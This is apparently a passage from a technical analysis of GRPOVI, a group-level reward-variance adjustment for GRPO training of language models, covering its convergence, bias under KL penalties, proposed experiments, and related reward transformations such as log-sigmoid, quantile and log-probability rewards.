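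In larger groups, GRPOVI could still speed up training by changing how the advantages are distributed. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) analyses GRPO's gradient by treating the responses as two clusters. Under this approximation, the gradient's size depends on the sum of the positive advantages, which is largest when half the group has one reward and the other half has another. In a group of four, the largest possible sum is 2. The original rewards in the running example give 1.6, and GRPOVI's adjusted rewards give 1.98 with equal reference probabilities. By this measure, the gradient grows by about a quarter, although the variance more than triples.

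The gain is not guaranteed. In the example with one dominant response, the original rewards already form two almost equal halves and give a sum of 2.00. GRPOVI moves a third response to the top, and the sum falls to 1.73. Also, a larger gradient helps only if it points in a useful direction, which is doubtful when the adjustment gives good and bad responses the same reward.

Razin and colleagues' experiments show that higher reward variance need not mean faster training with GRPO. They trained Pythia-1B with two public reward models, GRM-Gemma-2-2B and GRM-Llama-3.2-3B, which were equally accurate on the policy's own responses. The first had a reward variance of 0.405 and raised the ground-truth reward by 0.131. The second had a higher variance, 0.528, but raised the ground-truth reward by only 0.067, and its gain in proxy reward was also smaller, at 0.229 compared with 0.296 for the first.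 These runs did not test GRPOVI, and they sampled two responses per prompt, so GRPO ignored the size of the gap between the two rewards.

### The experiments

Yang and colleagues tested GRPOVI with these same two reward models. They fine-tuned Pythia on responses from UltraFeedback that ArmoRM preferred, then trained it with either GRPO or GRPOVI. They also used ArmoRM as the ground truth for evaluation, and normalised the rewards as Razin and colleagues had in their main experiment.

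Each batch contained four prompts, with a group of eight responses per prompt. Yang and colleagues trained for one pass over the prompts with a learning rate of 10⁻⁷. They repeated every configuration four times, saved eight evenly spaced checkpoints per run, and scored each checkpoint on both training and test prompts.

GRPOVI reached a higher average ground-truth reward than GRPO after the same number of steps, with both reward models and on both the training and test prompts. The improvement on the test prompts shows that GRPOVI did more than fit the training prompts. The scores came from a separate ground-truth model, not from the reward model used in training.

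These results support the claim that GRPOVI produced better models than GRPO after a short period of training, but they do not show why. The experiments compare GRPOVI only with standard GRPO, so they cannot separate the effect of the reference probabilities from the effect of pushing rewards to the bounds. A version with equal weights for all responses would test whether the probabilities help. Another useful comparison would give the better half of each group a reward of 1 and the rest 0, which maximises the sum of positive advantages without solving an optimisation problem.

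The runs don't test convergence because they last only one pass over the prompts, which is even shorter than the runs in Razin and colleagues' main experiment. A higher score at an early checkpoint could mean that GRPOVI moves faster towards the same policy, or that it moves towards a different one. Longer runs could distinguish these possibilities, especially with measurements of each policy's KL divergence from the reference policy. The published settings don't include a value for β.

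The experiments also do not show how GRPOVI performs with an unreliable reward model, and Yang and colleagues leave robustness to noise for future research. Robustness matters for this method because a small error that reverses the order of two responses can move their rewards from one bound to the other.

### Does GRPOVI explain the success of rule-based rewards?

DeepSeek trained its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with GRPO and rule-based rewards, such as right-or-wrong rewards from an automatic checker. Yang and colleagues see a resemblance to GRPOVI, whose two or three reward levels amount to judging responses as positive, neutral or negative. They suggest that such discrete rewards naturally have higher variance, and that this indirectly explains why rule-based rewards work well with GRPO.

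If rewards must lie between 0 and 1 and have a mean of V, their variance is at most V(1 − V), which they reach when every reward is exactly 0 or 1. With these bounds, GRPOVI leaves right-or-wrong rewards unchanged because their variance is already at the maximum.

But the comparison holds only for rewards with the same mean. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, a right-or-wrong reward has a variance of 0.0099, less than a sixth of the variance in the running example before any adjustment. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) points out that the variance is zero in a group whose responses are all correct or all wrong. GRPOVI cannot raise the variance of such a group when the bounds are 0 and 1, because a mean at either bound forces every reward to stay at that bound.

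A reliable rule-based checker also gives a correct answer a reward of 1 regardless of the other responses and the probability the initial policy gave it, whereas GRPOVI's reward for a response depends on both. The checker's accuracy is a simpler explanation for the success of rule-based rewards, and Yang and colleagues' experiments cannot rule it out because they use only reward models.

*ReDit* (2025) casts further doubt on the idea that the benefit comes from discrete levels. It adds small, zero-mean random noise to discrete rewards, which makes them continuous. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, GRPO with these rewards reached significantly higher average rewards early in training than standard GRPO. GRPOVI replaces continuous scores with two or three levels and ReDit does the reverse, yet both papers report faster training and attribute it to higher variance.

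## Where training with GRPOVI's adjusted rewards ends

Yang and colleagues compared how quickly GRPOVI and GRPO raise the reward, but they did not work out which policy GRPOVI converges to. The calculations below are original unless a source is cited. They use bounds of 0 and 1, and they assume equal reference probabilities until the discussion of dominant responses.

### If the adjusted rewards stayed fixed

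The proof that GRPOVI raises reward variance treats the adjusted reward as a fixed function of the response. In the running example, GRPOVI turns rewards of 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2 into 1, 1, 0.2 and 0. If these adjusted rewards stayed fixed throughout training, the KL-regularised optimum at β = 0.5 would change as follows.

| Original reward | Adjusted reward | Optimum, original rewards | Optimum, adjusted rewards |
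|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.445 | 0.428 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.244 | 0.428 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.200 | 0.086 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.110 | 0.058 |

GRPOVI never ranks a worse response above the best one, but it gives the second-best response the same reward, so training makes the two equally likely. The best response therefore loses probability when β is below about 0.64. The loss is small at β = 0.5, but at DeepSeekMath's value of 0.04 the best response falls from 99.9% to 50%. When β is above about 0.64, the best response gains probability because the wider gap to the bottom two responses matters more than the tie.

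On the original objective, the optimal policy for the original rewards scores 0.611, and the optimal policy for the adjusted rewards scores 0.555. The reference policy scores 0.55, so the optimal policy for the adjusted rewards achieves only about 8% of the possible improvement.

A test that measured only the average reward would miss this loss. The average original reward is higher under the adjusted optimum (0.697) than under the original optimum (0.670), because the adjusted rewards move the policy further from the reference policy (a KL divergence of 0.283 instead of 0.117). Lowering β to about 0.305 with the original rewards moves the policy equally far and gives a higher average reward of 0.733.

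Yang and colleagues describe their adjustment as preserving relative preferences, but it does not preserve their strength and does not always preserve their direction. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the original rewards imply that people prefer the best response to the second-best 57% of the time and the second-best to the third 52% of the time. The adjusted rewards change these figures to 50% and 69%.

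Without a KL penalty, any policy that divides all its probability between the first two responses is optimal for the adjusted rewards, including one that always gives the response worth 0.6. Training could end at that policy, because in a tabular policy the more likely of two tied responses keeps increasing its lead. The response worth 0.6 would only need to start slightly more likely than the other.

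The tie is the only obstacle in this simple setting. For a fixed reward, gradient ascent on a tabular softmax policy reaches the highest-reward response, as Mei, Dai and colleagues (2025) explain in *Ordering-based Conditions for Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods*. After t steps, the remaining error is proportional to 1/t, with a constant that depends on the starting policy. An adjustment that kept the responses in the same reward order and created no ties would therefore lead to the same response.

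### Rewards recomputed for every group

GRPOVI actually recalculates the rewards for every group, so two responses that tie in one group may not tie in the next.

In any group with unequal rewards, the best response gets a strictly higher adjusted reward than the worst. The adjusted rewards keep the order of the original ones, so the best and worst could tie only if all the adjusted rewards were equal. Their weighted variance would then be zero, which is impossible because the original variance is positive and GRPOVI never lowers it.

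Suppose the policy has narrowed to the responses with rewards 0.9 and 0.6, and a group of four contains two copies of each. The mean reward is 0.75, so both copies of the better response get an adjusted reward of 1, while one copy of the worse response gets 1 and the other gets 0. The better response therefore averages 1 and the worse one 0.5.

The argument extends to any policy if one response is strictly the best. Whenever a group contains both that response and a worse one, the best response's copies have a positive average advantage. In a tabular policy, the average update to a response's parameter is proportional to the response's probability times its average advantage, so the best response's parameter keeps rising. Without a KL penalty, a policy that gives the best response any probability is therefore stationary only if it gives that response all the probability.

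This does not yet rule out that training approaches a policy that always gives the response worth 0.6, while the best response becomes ever rarer. But near such a policy, the responses worth less than 0.6 die out. Almost every mixed group then compares 0.6 with 0.9, which pushes the policy towards the best response. This argument is a sketch, not a full convergence proof, and it assumes small steps and no sampling noise. Under those assumptions, recomputing the rewards restores the unregularised optimum that the fixed rewards can miss.

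With a small KL penalty, the best response still gets much of the probability. In Vojnovic and Yun's equation, every response's average advantage at a stationary policy is below β. In a group of G responses with unequal rewards, the highest advantage is at least 1/√(G−1), which is its value when all the other responses except one tie with the best. If the best response has probability q, the other G − 1 members include no copy of it with probability (1−q)^(G−1). Therefore

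(1−q)^(G−1) / √(G−1) < β

At β = 0.04, q must be at least 0.59 for groups of four and 0.27 for groups of eight. As β approaches zero, q approaches 1.

For very large groups, we can calculate the whole stationary policy. If the average reward in the group is V, GRPOVI gives a reward of 1 to the top fraction V of the group and 0 to the rest. The last column of this table shows the stationary policy we get by using the resulting advantages in Vojnovic and Yun's equation, again with β = 0.5.

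| Original reward | GRPO, very large groups | GRPOVI, very large groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.872 | 0.864 |
| 0.6 | 0.058 | 0.045 |
| 0.5 | 0.044 | 0.045 |
| 0.2 | 0.026 | 0.045 |

The tie between the two best responses has disappeared, and GRPOVI gives the best response almost the same probability as GRPO does. But GRPOVI no longer distinguishes between the other three. Copies of the best response fill the top fraction of the group, so every other response gets an adjusted reward of 0, whether its original reward was 0.6 or 0.2. The average original reward is 0.837 with GRPOVI and 0.847 with GRPO.

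GRPOVI can also slow the end of training. When nearly every response in a group is a copy of the one with reward 0.9, the original rewards have almost no variance, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation amplifies the small differences that remain. GRPOVI, applied literally, gives about 90% of the group a reward of 1 and the rest 0, so the standard deviation stays near 0.3. In Rad and colleagues' equations, the error rate falls as 1/t instead of 1/t² when the standard deviation does not vanish. Giving identical responses identical rewards would avoid this.

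A language model rarely gives the same long response twice, so training may never reach the stage where groups contain only copies of two responses, and ties near the top can last for the whole run. These ties become more common as the policy improves. In a group of eight with an average reward of 0.85, GRPOVI gives the best six responses a reward of 1, the seventh 0.8 and the last 0. The advantages are 0.46 for the best six, −0.15 for the seventh and −2.59 for the last. Training on this group pushes the policy away from the worst response but doesn't favor any of the best six over the others.

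### When a better response earns less

GRPOVI preserves the order of rewards only within a group. In the running example, the response with a reward of 0.6 gets an adjusted reward of 1. In a group with rewards of 0.95, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the first three get 1 and the last gets 0.35, which keeps the mean at 0.8375. So a response with a reward of 0.7 can get a much lower adjusted reward than a response with 0.6 in another group.

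Such reversals also occur in plain GRPO, which gives the response with reward 0.7 an advantage of −1.43 in this group and the one with reward 0.6 an advantage of 0.2 in the running example. Averaged over many groups, however, plain GRPO always gives the better response a higher advantage, because raising a response's reward always raises its advantage if the rest of the group stays the same.

GRPOVI does not have this property. Suppose three members of a group have rewards of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the fourth has a reward of either 0.7 or 0.9.

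| Reward of the fourth response | Adjusted rewards in the group, best first | Its advantage, GRPOVI | Its advantage, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1, 0.7, 0, 0 | 1.31 | 1.27 |
| 0.9 | 1, 0.9, 0, 0 | 1.10 | 1.49 |

Both responses get the maximum reward of 1. The better one also raises the group's mean reward by 0.05, and GRPOVI preserves that mean by adding 0.2 to the runner-up's reward. GRPO then compares the better response with a runner-up that has a higher reward, so the better response gets a lower advantage.

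*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* gives a general formula for this effect. When GRPO uses groups of K responses and does not divide by the standard deviation, the average update gives a weight of 1 to a response's own reward and a weight of −1/(K−1) to the change that response causes in the other members' total reward.

The reversal can persist after averaging over groups. Suppose the reference policy is equally likely to give any of 100 responses. One has a reward of 0.9, one has 0.7 and the other 98 have about 0.4. At the start of training with groups of four, the average advantage is 0.99 for the best response and 1.09 for the second-best. The second-best response therefore gains probability faster at first, which could affect an early checkpoint.

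A strong KL penalty would make the reversal permanent. At β = 4, GRPOVI's stationary policy gives the second-best response a probability of 1.38% and the best response 1.33%. A penalty this strong is unrealistic, and when β is small, the best response cannot stay so rare because of the bound derived above.

The paper proposes a correction called Team-GRPO, which credits each response with its effect on the group's total reward. With equal reference probabilities, GRPOVI leaves that total unchanged. The credit for response k then simplifies to

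K/(K−1) · (r_k − group mean)

where the rewards are the original ones. Team-GRPO would thus remove the bias, but only by cancelling GRPOVI's adjustment altogether.

### One probable response sets the bar

In a language model, one response often has nearly all of a group's weight. If the log-probability of each token varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.5, the log-probability of a 400-token response has a standard deviation of 10. Among eight such responses, the most probable is typically about 300 times as likely as the next.

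These ratios can be extreme. In the Team-GRPO paper's experiments with open-ended prompts, a model trained with GRPO on responses of up to 512 tokens reached a KL divergence of 123 from the original model. This means that its responses were, by geometric mean, about 10^53 times as likely under the trained model as under the original.

The dominant response becomes the standard against which the rest of the group is judged. The table shows what happens to a response with a reward of 0.6 in a group with rewards of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2.

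| Response with nearly all the weight | Adjusted rewards | Advantage of the response worth 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9, 0, 0, 0 | −0.58 |
| 0.8 | 1, 0.8, 0, 0 | −0.99 |
| 0.6 | 1, 1, 0.6, 0 | −0.12 |
| 0.2 | 1, 1, 1, 0.2 | 0.58 |

Plain GRPO gives this response an advantage of −0.09 in all four cases. With GRPOVI, the response becomes more or less likely depending on which member of the group the reference policy favours.

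Dominance does not change the idealised result without a KL penalty, because the argument that the best response beats the worst holds for any positive weights. But it can make that result much harder to reach. While a mediocre response dominates the groups, all better responses tie at 1, and the most likely of them gains probability relative to the others. The best response may be very rare by the time the mediocre one disappears and the tie breaks.

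With a KL penalty, the reference probabilities affect the stationary policy through both the penalty and the adjusted rewards, whereas they affect the KL-regularised optimum only through the penalty. GRPOVI also samples from the current policy but weights by the reference policy. Importance weights could address this mismatch.

### The case for a change of speed only

There are good reasons to think GRPOVI changes only the speed of training. In groups of two with unequal rewards, its advantages are the same as GRPO's. Right-or-wrong rewards are already at the bounds, so GRPOVI leaves them unchanged. For other rewards, a tabular policy without a KL penalty should still end at the best response. Rad and colleagues' result for noisy but informative checkers suggests the same conclusion.

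This case depends on having no KL penalty. With one, training settles where the push from the rewards balances the pull towards the reference policy, so an adjustment that changes the push generally changes where training settles.

Where training ends also depends on the policy's parameters. Mei and colleagues studied policies that score each response by a weighted sum of a few numerical features. They proved that ordinary policy-gradient training reaches the best response if some choice of weights ranks all responses in the same order as the rewards and the features meet one further condition. The ranking requirement depends only on the order of the rewards, so a fixed adjustment that keeps the order and creates no ties cannot violate it. GRPOVI's adjusted rewards can create ties and reverse the order between groups, so this guarantee does not cover them.

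Training can fail when the features do not allow the right ranking. In one example, four responses have rewards of 9, 8, 7 and 6, and the policy has only two parameters. Training finds the best response, but if the features of the two middle responses are swapped, it gets stuck on the one worth 8. Even the successful run was extremely slow, and its plotted path covers 8.5 million iterations.

It is also uncertain whether GRPOVI speeds up training. In the running example, it changes the advantages from 1.4, 0.2, −0.2 and −1.4 to 0.99, 0.99, −0.77 and −1.21, which alters their relative sizes but not their overall size.

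For a tabular policy that gives the four responses equal probability, the original shape is the best one for raising the original reward. A small step based on this group raises the expected reward in proportion to

Σ (r_i − mean) · A_i

GRPO's advantages are proportional to r_i − mean, which makes this sum as large as it can be for advantages whose squares add up to 4. The sum is 1.00 for GRPO and 0.86 for GRPOVI, so GRPOVI's first step gains 14% less.

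Yang and colleagues nevertheless measured faster gains in a language model. The cause is probably something this calculation leaves out, such as shared parameters, unequal probabilities or errors in the reward model. They also measured progress on the ground truth, which an adjustment could speed up even if it slows progress on the training reward.

### Switching back to the original reward

Developers could use GRPOVI early in training and then train on the original rewards until the policy stops changing. The KL-regularised optimum does not depend on where training starts, so if the second phase converges to it, the bias from the first phase disappears.

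This works only if the second phase optimises the intended objective. Switching from GRPOVI to plain GRPO leads at best to GRPO's stationary policy. Developers would also need Vojnovic and Yun's two corrections to reach the RLHF optimum.

Developers must also keep the original reference policy, because replacing it with one trained on the adjusted rewards carries the bias into the second phase's optimum. Suppose they train to the optimum for the fixed adjusted rewards at β = 0.5, make that policy the new reference policy and then switch back to the original rewards. The new optimum makes the response worth 0.6 about 6 times as likely as the one worth 0.5, whereas the original optimum makes it only 1.2 times as likely.

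Good responses must not become too rare during the first phase. In Rad and colleagues' model, a response whose probability reaches zero never returns. A softmax policy never gives a response exactly zero probability, but a response that the model hardly ever samples gets hardly any updates. *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calculates that if a model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts and the reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, about 98.7% of groups produce no update, even with groups of 128.

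The second phase also needs enough time. In a tabular policy close to the KL-regularised optimum, the error in a response's log-probability shrinks at a rate of roughly β times the response's probability. Measuring time as the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, a response with probability 0.11 at β = 0.5 loses most of its error in about 18 units, while one with probability 0.001 at β = 0.04 takes about 25,000. A weak penalty therefore needs a long second phase, and reducing the learning rate to almost zero near the end of training would leave much of the bias in place.

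Without a KL penalty, switching back to the original rewards can work if one response is strictly the best, but the time it takes depends on how likely that response is at the switch. Training with the adjusted rewards first helps if it makes that response more likely and hurts if it makes it less likely.

When responses share parameters, the first phase can even determine where the second one ends. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Mei et al., 2025) gives two examples in which training finds the best response from every starting point, and two in which it fails from some starting points at any learning rate. If GRPOVI leaves the policy at one of those failing points, training on the original rewards will not bring it to the best response.

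### An experiment to measure the bias

A small experiment could measure the bias directly by following the setup in the Team-GRPO paper. In that setup, a language model, Qwen3.5-9B, answers each prompt with one of four letters, so researchers can calculate its exact policy from the scores it assigns to the letters. They trained it on 128 prompts for 500 steps. In all 12 runs with a formula for the stationary policy, the differences between the predicted and actual probabilities added up to at most 0.018.

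To test GRPOVI, researchers could give the four letters rewards of 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2. They would first fine-tune the model to choose each letter a quarter of the time, and use that model as the reference policy. A group of four answers has only 256 possible sequences, so a computer could calculate the average advantages exactly and predict the stationary policy. The paper proves that GRPO's clipping rule does not change which policies are stationary if the steps are small enough, so the prediction can ignore clipping.

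The runs would compare GRPO, GRPOVI and the fixed rewards of 1, 1, 0.2 and 0, each with β at 0, 0.04 and 0.5. GRPO and GRPOVI should end at the same policy with groups of two, so runs with that group size would serve as a check. A second series with unequal reference probabilities would measure the effect of dominance. A version of GRPOVI that always uses equal weights would show how much of the effect comes from the reference probabilities.

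For β above zero, the loss under the original objective is

J(π_opt) − J(π) = β · KL(π‖π_opt)

where π is the policy at the end of the run. The predicted loss for the fixed adjusted rewards at β = 0.5 is 0.056, if the algorithm optimises the RLHF objective. Plain GRPO also has a loss by this measure, so the bias due to GRPOVI is the difference between the two.

One way to test whether GRPOVI changes the final policy is to swap the rewards of the GRPO and GRPOVI runs once both have levelled off, then continue training. If GRPOVI changes only the speed of training, neither policy should move. If it changes the stationary policy, each run should move towards the policy where the other stopped. If the predicted stationary policies differ but a run doesn't move, it may be stuck, and starting from several different policies would help to reveal this.

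At selected checkpoints, the researchers could also compare GRPOVI's average update with the gradient of the original objective. *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* separates differences between updates into scale, rotation and variance. Scale changes the length of the steps, while rotation changes their direction and so can change where training ends. For the single group in the running example, treated as a tabular policy with no KL penalty, GRPOVI rotates the update by about 31 degrees.

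The four-letter test cannot show how GRPOVI behaves with long responses, whose reference probabilities differ so widely. For these, researchers could fit a curve to a long run and estimate where it levels off. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

where C is the computing power spent so far, R(C) is the average reward on held-out prompts and R₀ is its starting value. A is the level that the curve approaches. C_mid is the amount of computing power at which half the gain has occurred, and B determines how steeply the curve rises. If GRPOVI changes only the speed, it should change B or C_mid but not A.

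In the experiments, some methods that looked better early on had a lower A. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised A from 0.52 to 0.61. Three ways of normalising advantages, including GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation and no division at all, gave similar results. These runs used right-or-wrong rewards on mathematics problems and no KL penalty, so we can't predict from them what GRPOVI would do with a reward model.

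The fits also require long runs. Khatri and colleagues usually left out roughly the first 1,500 GPU hours because including them made the estimates less stable. Eight checkpoints from a single pass over the prompts, as in Yang and colleagues' experiments, are unlikely to be enough for such a fit.

Two different policies can have the same average reward, so equal values of A would not prove that GRPO and GRPOVI end at the same policy. Researchers should also compare checkpoints at equal KL divergence from the reference policy and repeat the reward swap, checking whether the responses change as well as the score.

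## Reward transformations meant to change the optimum

GRPOVI changes the optimum as a side effect of spreading out the rewards. Other methods change it deliberately, on the view that raw rewards describe the wrong target. A reward model is trained to predict how often people prefer one response to another, which is different from how much better that response is. However, the KL-regularised optimum depends on the exact size of every reward gap.

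### A reward with diminishing returns

*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) argues that rewards should have diminishing returns. In its example, people prefer response A to an ordinary answer 99% of the time, and response B to the same answer 99.9% of the time. Both are good, and few readers would care which one they got. But under the Bradley-Terry model, B's reward is 2.3 higher, so at β = 1 the KL-regularised optimum multiplies the odds of B over A by 10.

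They begin with the policy they want. A response counts as good if a person would prefer it to a chosen baseline response, and the target is π_ref(y)·P(good|y)^(1/β), normalised. At β = 1, this is the distribution of the reference policy's responses given that they are good. The KL-regularised optimum has exactly this form if the reward is log P(good|y). The Bradley-Terry model supplies that probability, so the transformed reward is

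u(y) = log σ(r(y) − r_base), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z))

where r_base is the baseline's reward. At β = 1, the odds of B over A now rise by less than 1%.

The slope of this function is the probability that a person prefers the baseline. It is close to 1 for bad responses, so the gaps between their rewards hardly change, and close to 0 for very good ones. The transformation strictly preserves the order of rewards, but because its slope is always below 1, it shrinks every gap and so lowers the reward variance under every policy. It therefore doesn't help with the slow training that GRPOVI is meant to fix.

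In the running example, with a baseline reward of 0.6, the transformation lowers the reward variance from 0.0625 to 0.0165. At β = 0.25, it also lowers the optimal probability of the best response from 0.639 to 0.439. Reducing β to about 0.122 moves the optimum as far from the reference policy as it was before the transformation, and raises that probability to 0.632. A smaller β almost undoes the transformation here because the rewards are so close together that the function is nearly a straight line between them. A smaller β cannot do this for A and B. At β = 0.1, the transformed reward raises the odds of B over A by about 9%, while the raw reward multiplies them by roughly 10 billion.

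Wang and colleagues also needed a smaller β with the transformed reward to reach the same KL divergence. For helpfulness, they used values from 0.020 to 0.140, compared with 0.088 to 0.285 for the raw reward.

They used PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), a predecessor of GRPO, to train a small version of Google's PaLM 2 on dialogues from Anthropic, with one reward model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. The harmlessness baseline was a stock refusal. For helpfulness, they estimated the 85th percentile of the initial policy's rewards from 64 sampled responses per prompt. Each run lasted 20,000 steps, which they found sufficient for convergence, so the experiment compares final policies, not just training speed.

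Policies trained with the transformed reward had higher win rates against the initial policy at every KL divergence, according to two separate judge models. At similar divergences, they also produced fewer very bad responses and fewer with suspiciously high rewards. They relied less on tricks that the reward models overvalued, such as formatting answers as lists or telling the user to see a professional.

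Wang and colleagues then tested the two parts of the formula separately. Subtracting the baseline reward alone made no difference, as expected, because it shifts all rewards for a prompt equally. Applying the log-sigmoid function without the baseline did worse than using the raw reward. Human comparisons determine a reward only up to an arbitrary constant for each prompt, and that constant affects the optimum only once a nonlinear function is applied to the reward. Squaring a learned reward has the same problem.

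The transformation also changes how two rewards combine. Suppose one response has a 90% chance of beating the helpfulness baseline and a 90% chance of beating the harmlessness baseline, while another has chances of 45% and 99%. The two responses have the same total raw reward. But if the two judgements are independent, the first response beats both baselines 81% of the time and the second only 45%. The sum of a response's log-sigmoid rewards is the logarithm of this joint probability, so at β = 1 the odds of the first response over the second rise by a factor of 1.8. In the experiments, policies trained on this sum beat the initial policy on both helpfulness and harmlessness more often than policies trained on a weighted sum of raw rewards did.

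### Replacing rewards with quantiles

*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun et al., 2025; first posted in 2024) discards the size of the reward gaps. It replaces a response's reward with its quantile, the share of the reference policy's responses to the same prompt that score lower, counting ties as half.

If the rewards are continuous, ties have zero probability. A response then has a quantile of at most u exactly when it belongs to the worst fraction u of the reference policy's responses, which happens with probability u. Quantiles are therefore uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 under the reference policy, and their variance is

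∫ u² du − (1/2)² = 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12

Every prompt starts with this variance of about 0.083, however close together its original rewards were. Razin and colleagues multiplied half of the prompts' rewards by 0.001, which would not change the quantiles.

The KL-regularised optimum gives quantile u a density proportional to exp(u/β), because the density under the reference policy is constant. Its average quantile is

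1/(1 − exp(−1/β)) − β

which is also the probability that a response from the optimal policy beats one from the reference policy. This win rate and the KL divergence are the same for every prompt and every reward model.

| β | Average quantile | KL divergence from the reference policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.657 | 0.15 |
| 0.25 | 0.769 | 0.48 |
| 0.1 | 0.900 | 1.30 |
| 0.04 | 0.960 | 2.22 |

A strictly order-preserving adjustment of the original rewards doesn't change the quantiles, so it changes neither their variance nor this optimum. But the optimum for the quantiles usually differs from the one for the original rewards. In the running example, the quantiles are 0.875, 0.625, 0.375 and 0.125. The gap between the second-best and third-best responses grows from 0.1 to 0.25, so at β = 0.25 the second-best becomes 2.7 times as likely as the third-best instead of 1.5 times.

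The guaranteed variance is a drawback when all the responses to a prompt are equally good and the reward model's scores differ only by noise, because the quantiles spread that noise over the whole range from 0 to 1. Exact ties avoid this problem, since every response then gets 0.5.

When rewards only mark responses right or wrong, many responses tie. If the reference policy succeeds with probability p, a correct response gets a quantile of 1 − p/2 and an incorrect one gets (1 − p)/2. The gap between the two rewards shrinks from 1 to 1/2 whatever the value of p, so switching to quantiles changes the optimum as doubling β would. The variance falls to p(1 − p)/4, a quarter of its original value.

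### Matching the reward to how people use the model

Developers often sample N responses and keep the one with the highest reward, a procedure called best-of-N. An attacker can keep asking until the model gives a harmful answer. A policy that is best for a single response may not be best for best-of-N or for resisting repeated attacks.

Balashankar and colleagues prove that for any such selection procedure, some transformed reward makes the ideal policy π* the KL-regularised optimum. One such reward is β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)), but calculating it requires already knowing π*. In practice, they apply a function to the quantile u. Since quantiles have the same distribution for every prompt, they could compare functions by calculation before training any model. The functions exp(10u) for best-of-4 and −exp(−10u) for the worst of four responses came close to the best possible trade-off between win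 rate and KL divergence.

These two functions have opposite effects on the optimum but the same effect on the variance. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, each has a variance of 0.040 under the reference policy, less than half that of the plain quantile. The first spreads the best tenth of responses over 63% of its range, and the second does the same for the worst tenth.

Another option is to use the logarithm of the quantile as the reward, which has a variance of 1 for every prompt. With β = 1/(N − 1), its KL-regularised optimum is exactly the distribution that best-of-N sampling from the reference policy produces. For N = 4, this optimum beats the reference policy 80.0% of the time, compared with 80.4% for the plain-quantile optimum at the same KL divergence.

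In their experiments, Balashankar and colleagues used a larger version of PaLM 2 and estimated each quantile from 100 reference responses per prompt. They trained with PPO, using β between 0.01 and 0.09, and had a separate, larger model judge the results. For helpfulness and harmlessness, plain quantiles gave a better trade-off between win rate and KL divergence than existing methods did. For summarising Reddit posts, the trade-off was about equal. With the exponential functions, win rates were higher than the best existing method's by up to 3% for best-of-4 helpfulness, 8% for best-of-4 summaries and 5% for worst-of-4 harmlessness.

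With 100 samples, the estimated quantiles are only guaranteed to be within about 0.14 of the true ones at 95% confidence, and any response that beats all 100 samples gets a quantile of 1. At β = 0.01, the exact optimum would draw 63% of its responses from the reference policy's top 1%, so many of the trained policy's responses would tie. The estimate still never ranks a worse response above a better one, but it no longer strictly preserves order among the best responses.

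Another of their tests is harder to interpret. They added a telltale phrase to the preferred responses when training reward models, then moved it to the rejected responses for evaluation. Calibrated reward models, which use quantiles, were more accurate than ordinary ones. But exact quantiles never change which of two responses to a prompt scores higher, so the improvement must come from something else, such as how the researchers trained the calibrated models or estimated their scores.

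### Adding log-probabilities to the reward

A reward can also include the probability that the reference policy gives to the response. Let c be a constant and add −cβ log π_ref(y) to the reward. The unnormalised optimum becomes

π_ref(y) · exp((r(y) − cβ log π_ref(y))/β) = π_ref(y)^(1−c) · exp(r(y)/β)

The adjustment replaces π_ref with π_ref to the power 1 − c. A positive c favours responses that are unlikely under π_ref, and at c = 1 the reference policy disappears from the formula. A negative c gives the reference policy more influence.

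The table applies this rule to the four rewards of the running example at β = 0.25. The reference policy gives the worst response a probability of 0.7 and each of the others 0.1.

| c | Reward variance under the reference policy | Optimal probability, reward 0.9 | Optimal probability, reward 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.009 | 0.223 | 0.665 |
| 0 | 0.054 | 0.518 | 0.221 |
| 0.5 | 0.114 | 0.601 | 0.097 |
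| 1 | 0.199 | 0.639 | 0.039 |

The variance almost quadruples between c = 0 and c = 1. The increase can be larger for long responses. If their log-probabilities have a standard deviation of 10, the added term alone has a variance of 0.16 at β = 0.04 and c = 1. The term's effect on the optimum is known exactly, and subtracting the term restores the original optimum. GRPOVI also uses the reference policy's probabilities to raise the variance, but it sorts each group's rewards into at most three levels, so no formula this simple describes its optimum.

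An entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for being random, has a similar effect. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, derive the optimum for a KL penalty of strength β with an entropy bonus of strength η. It is proportional to

π_ref(y)^(β/(β+η)) · exp(r(y)/(β+η))

This is the rule above with penalty strength β + η and c = η/(β + η). The bonus flattens the reference policy and weakens the reward's influence.

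The rule assumes that training optimises the stated objective, which standard GRPO does not do. Vojnovic and Yun showed that its penalty has the gradient of KL(π_ref‖π). In *EMA Policy Gradient*, Zhang and Ba (2026) list estimates that have the right gradient at each token. They also note that GRPO penalises each token only for its own divergence, whereas the full KL penalty also counts the token's effect on the divergence of later tokens. They recommend the per-token penalty for long reasoning, but the rule applies to the full penalty.

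GRPO's division by the standard deviation causes a further problem because it rescales the added term but not the penalty. If the standard deviation stayed at 0.25, c = 1 would act like c = 4. The optimum would then contain π_ref to the power −3, which strongly favours the responses least likely under the reference policy.

### Evening out the good responses

GX-Chen and colleagues wanted to prevent mode collapse, in which a policy gives only one or a few of many good responses. They argue that the optimal policy under the usual objective is often collapsed in this way. When β is 0.001 and two responses are equally likely under the reference policy, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the higher-reward response about 10^43 times as likely as the other at the optimum. Responses with equal rewards keep their reference odds, so a rare correct answer stays rare relative to a common one at any β.

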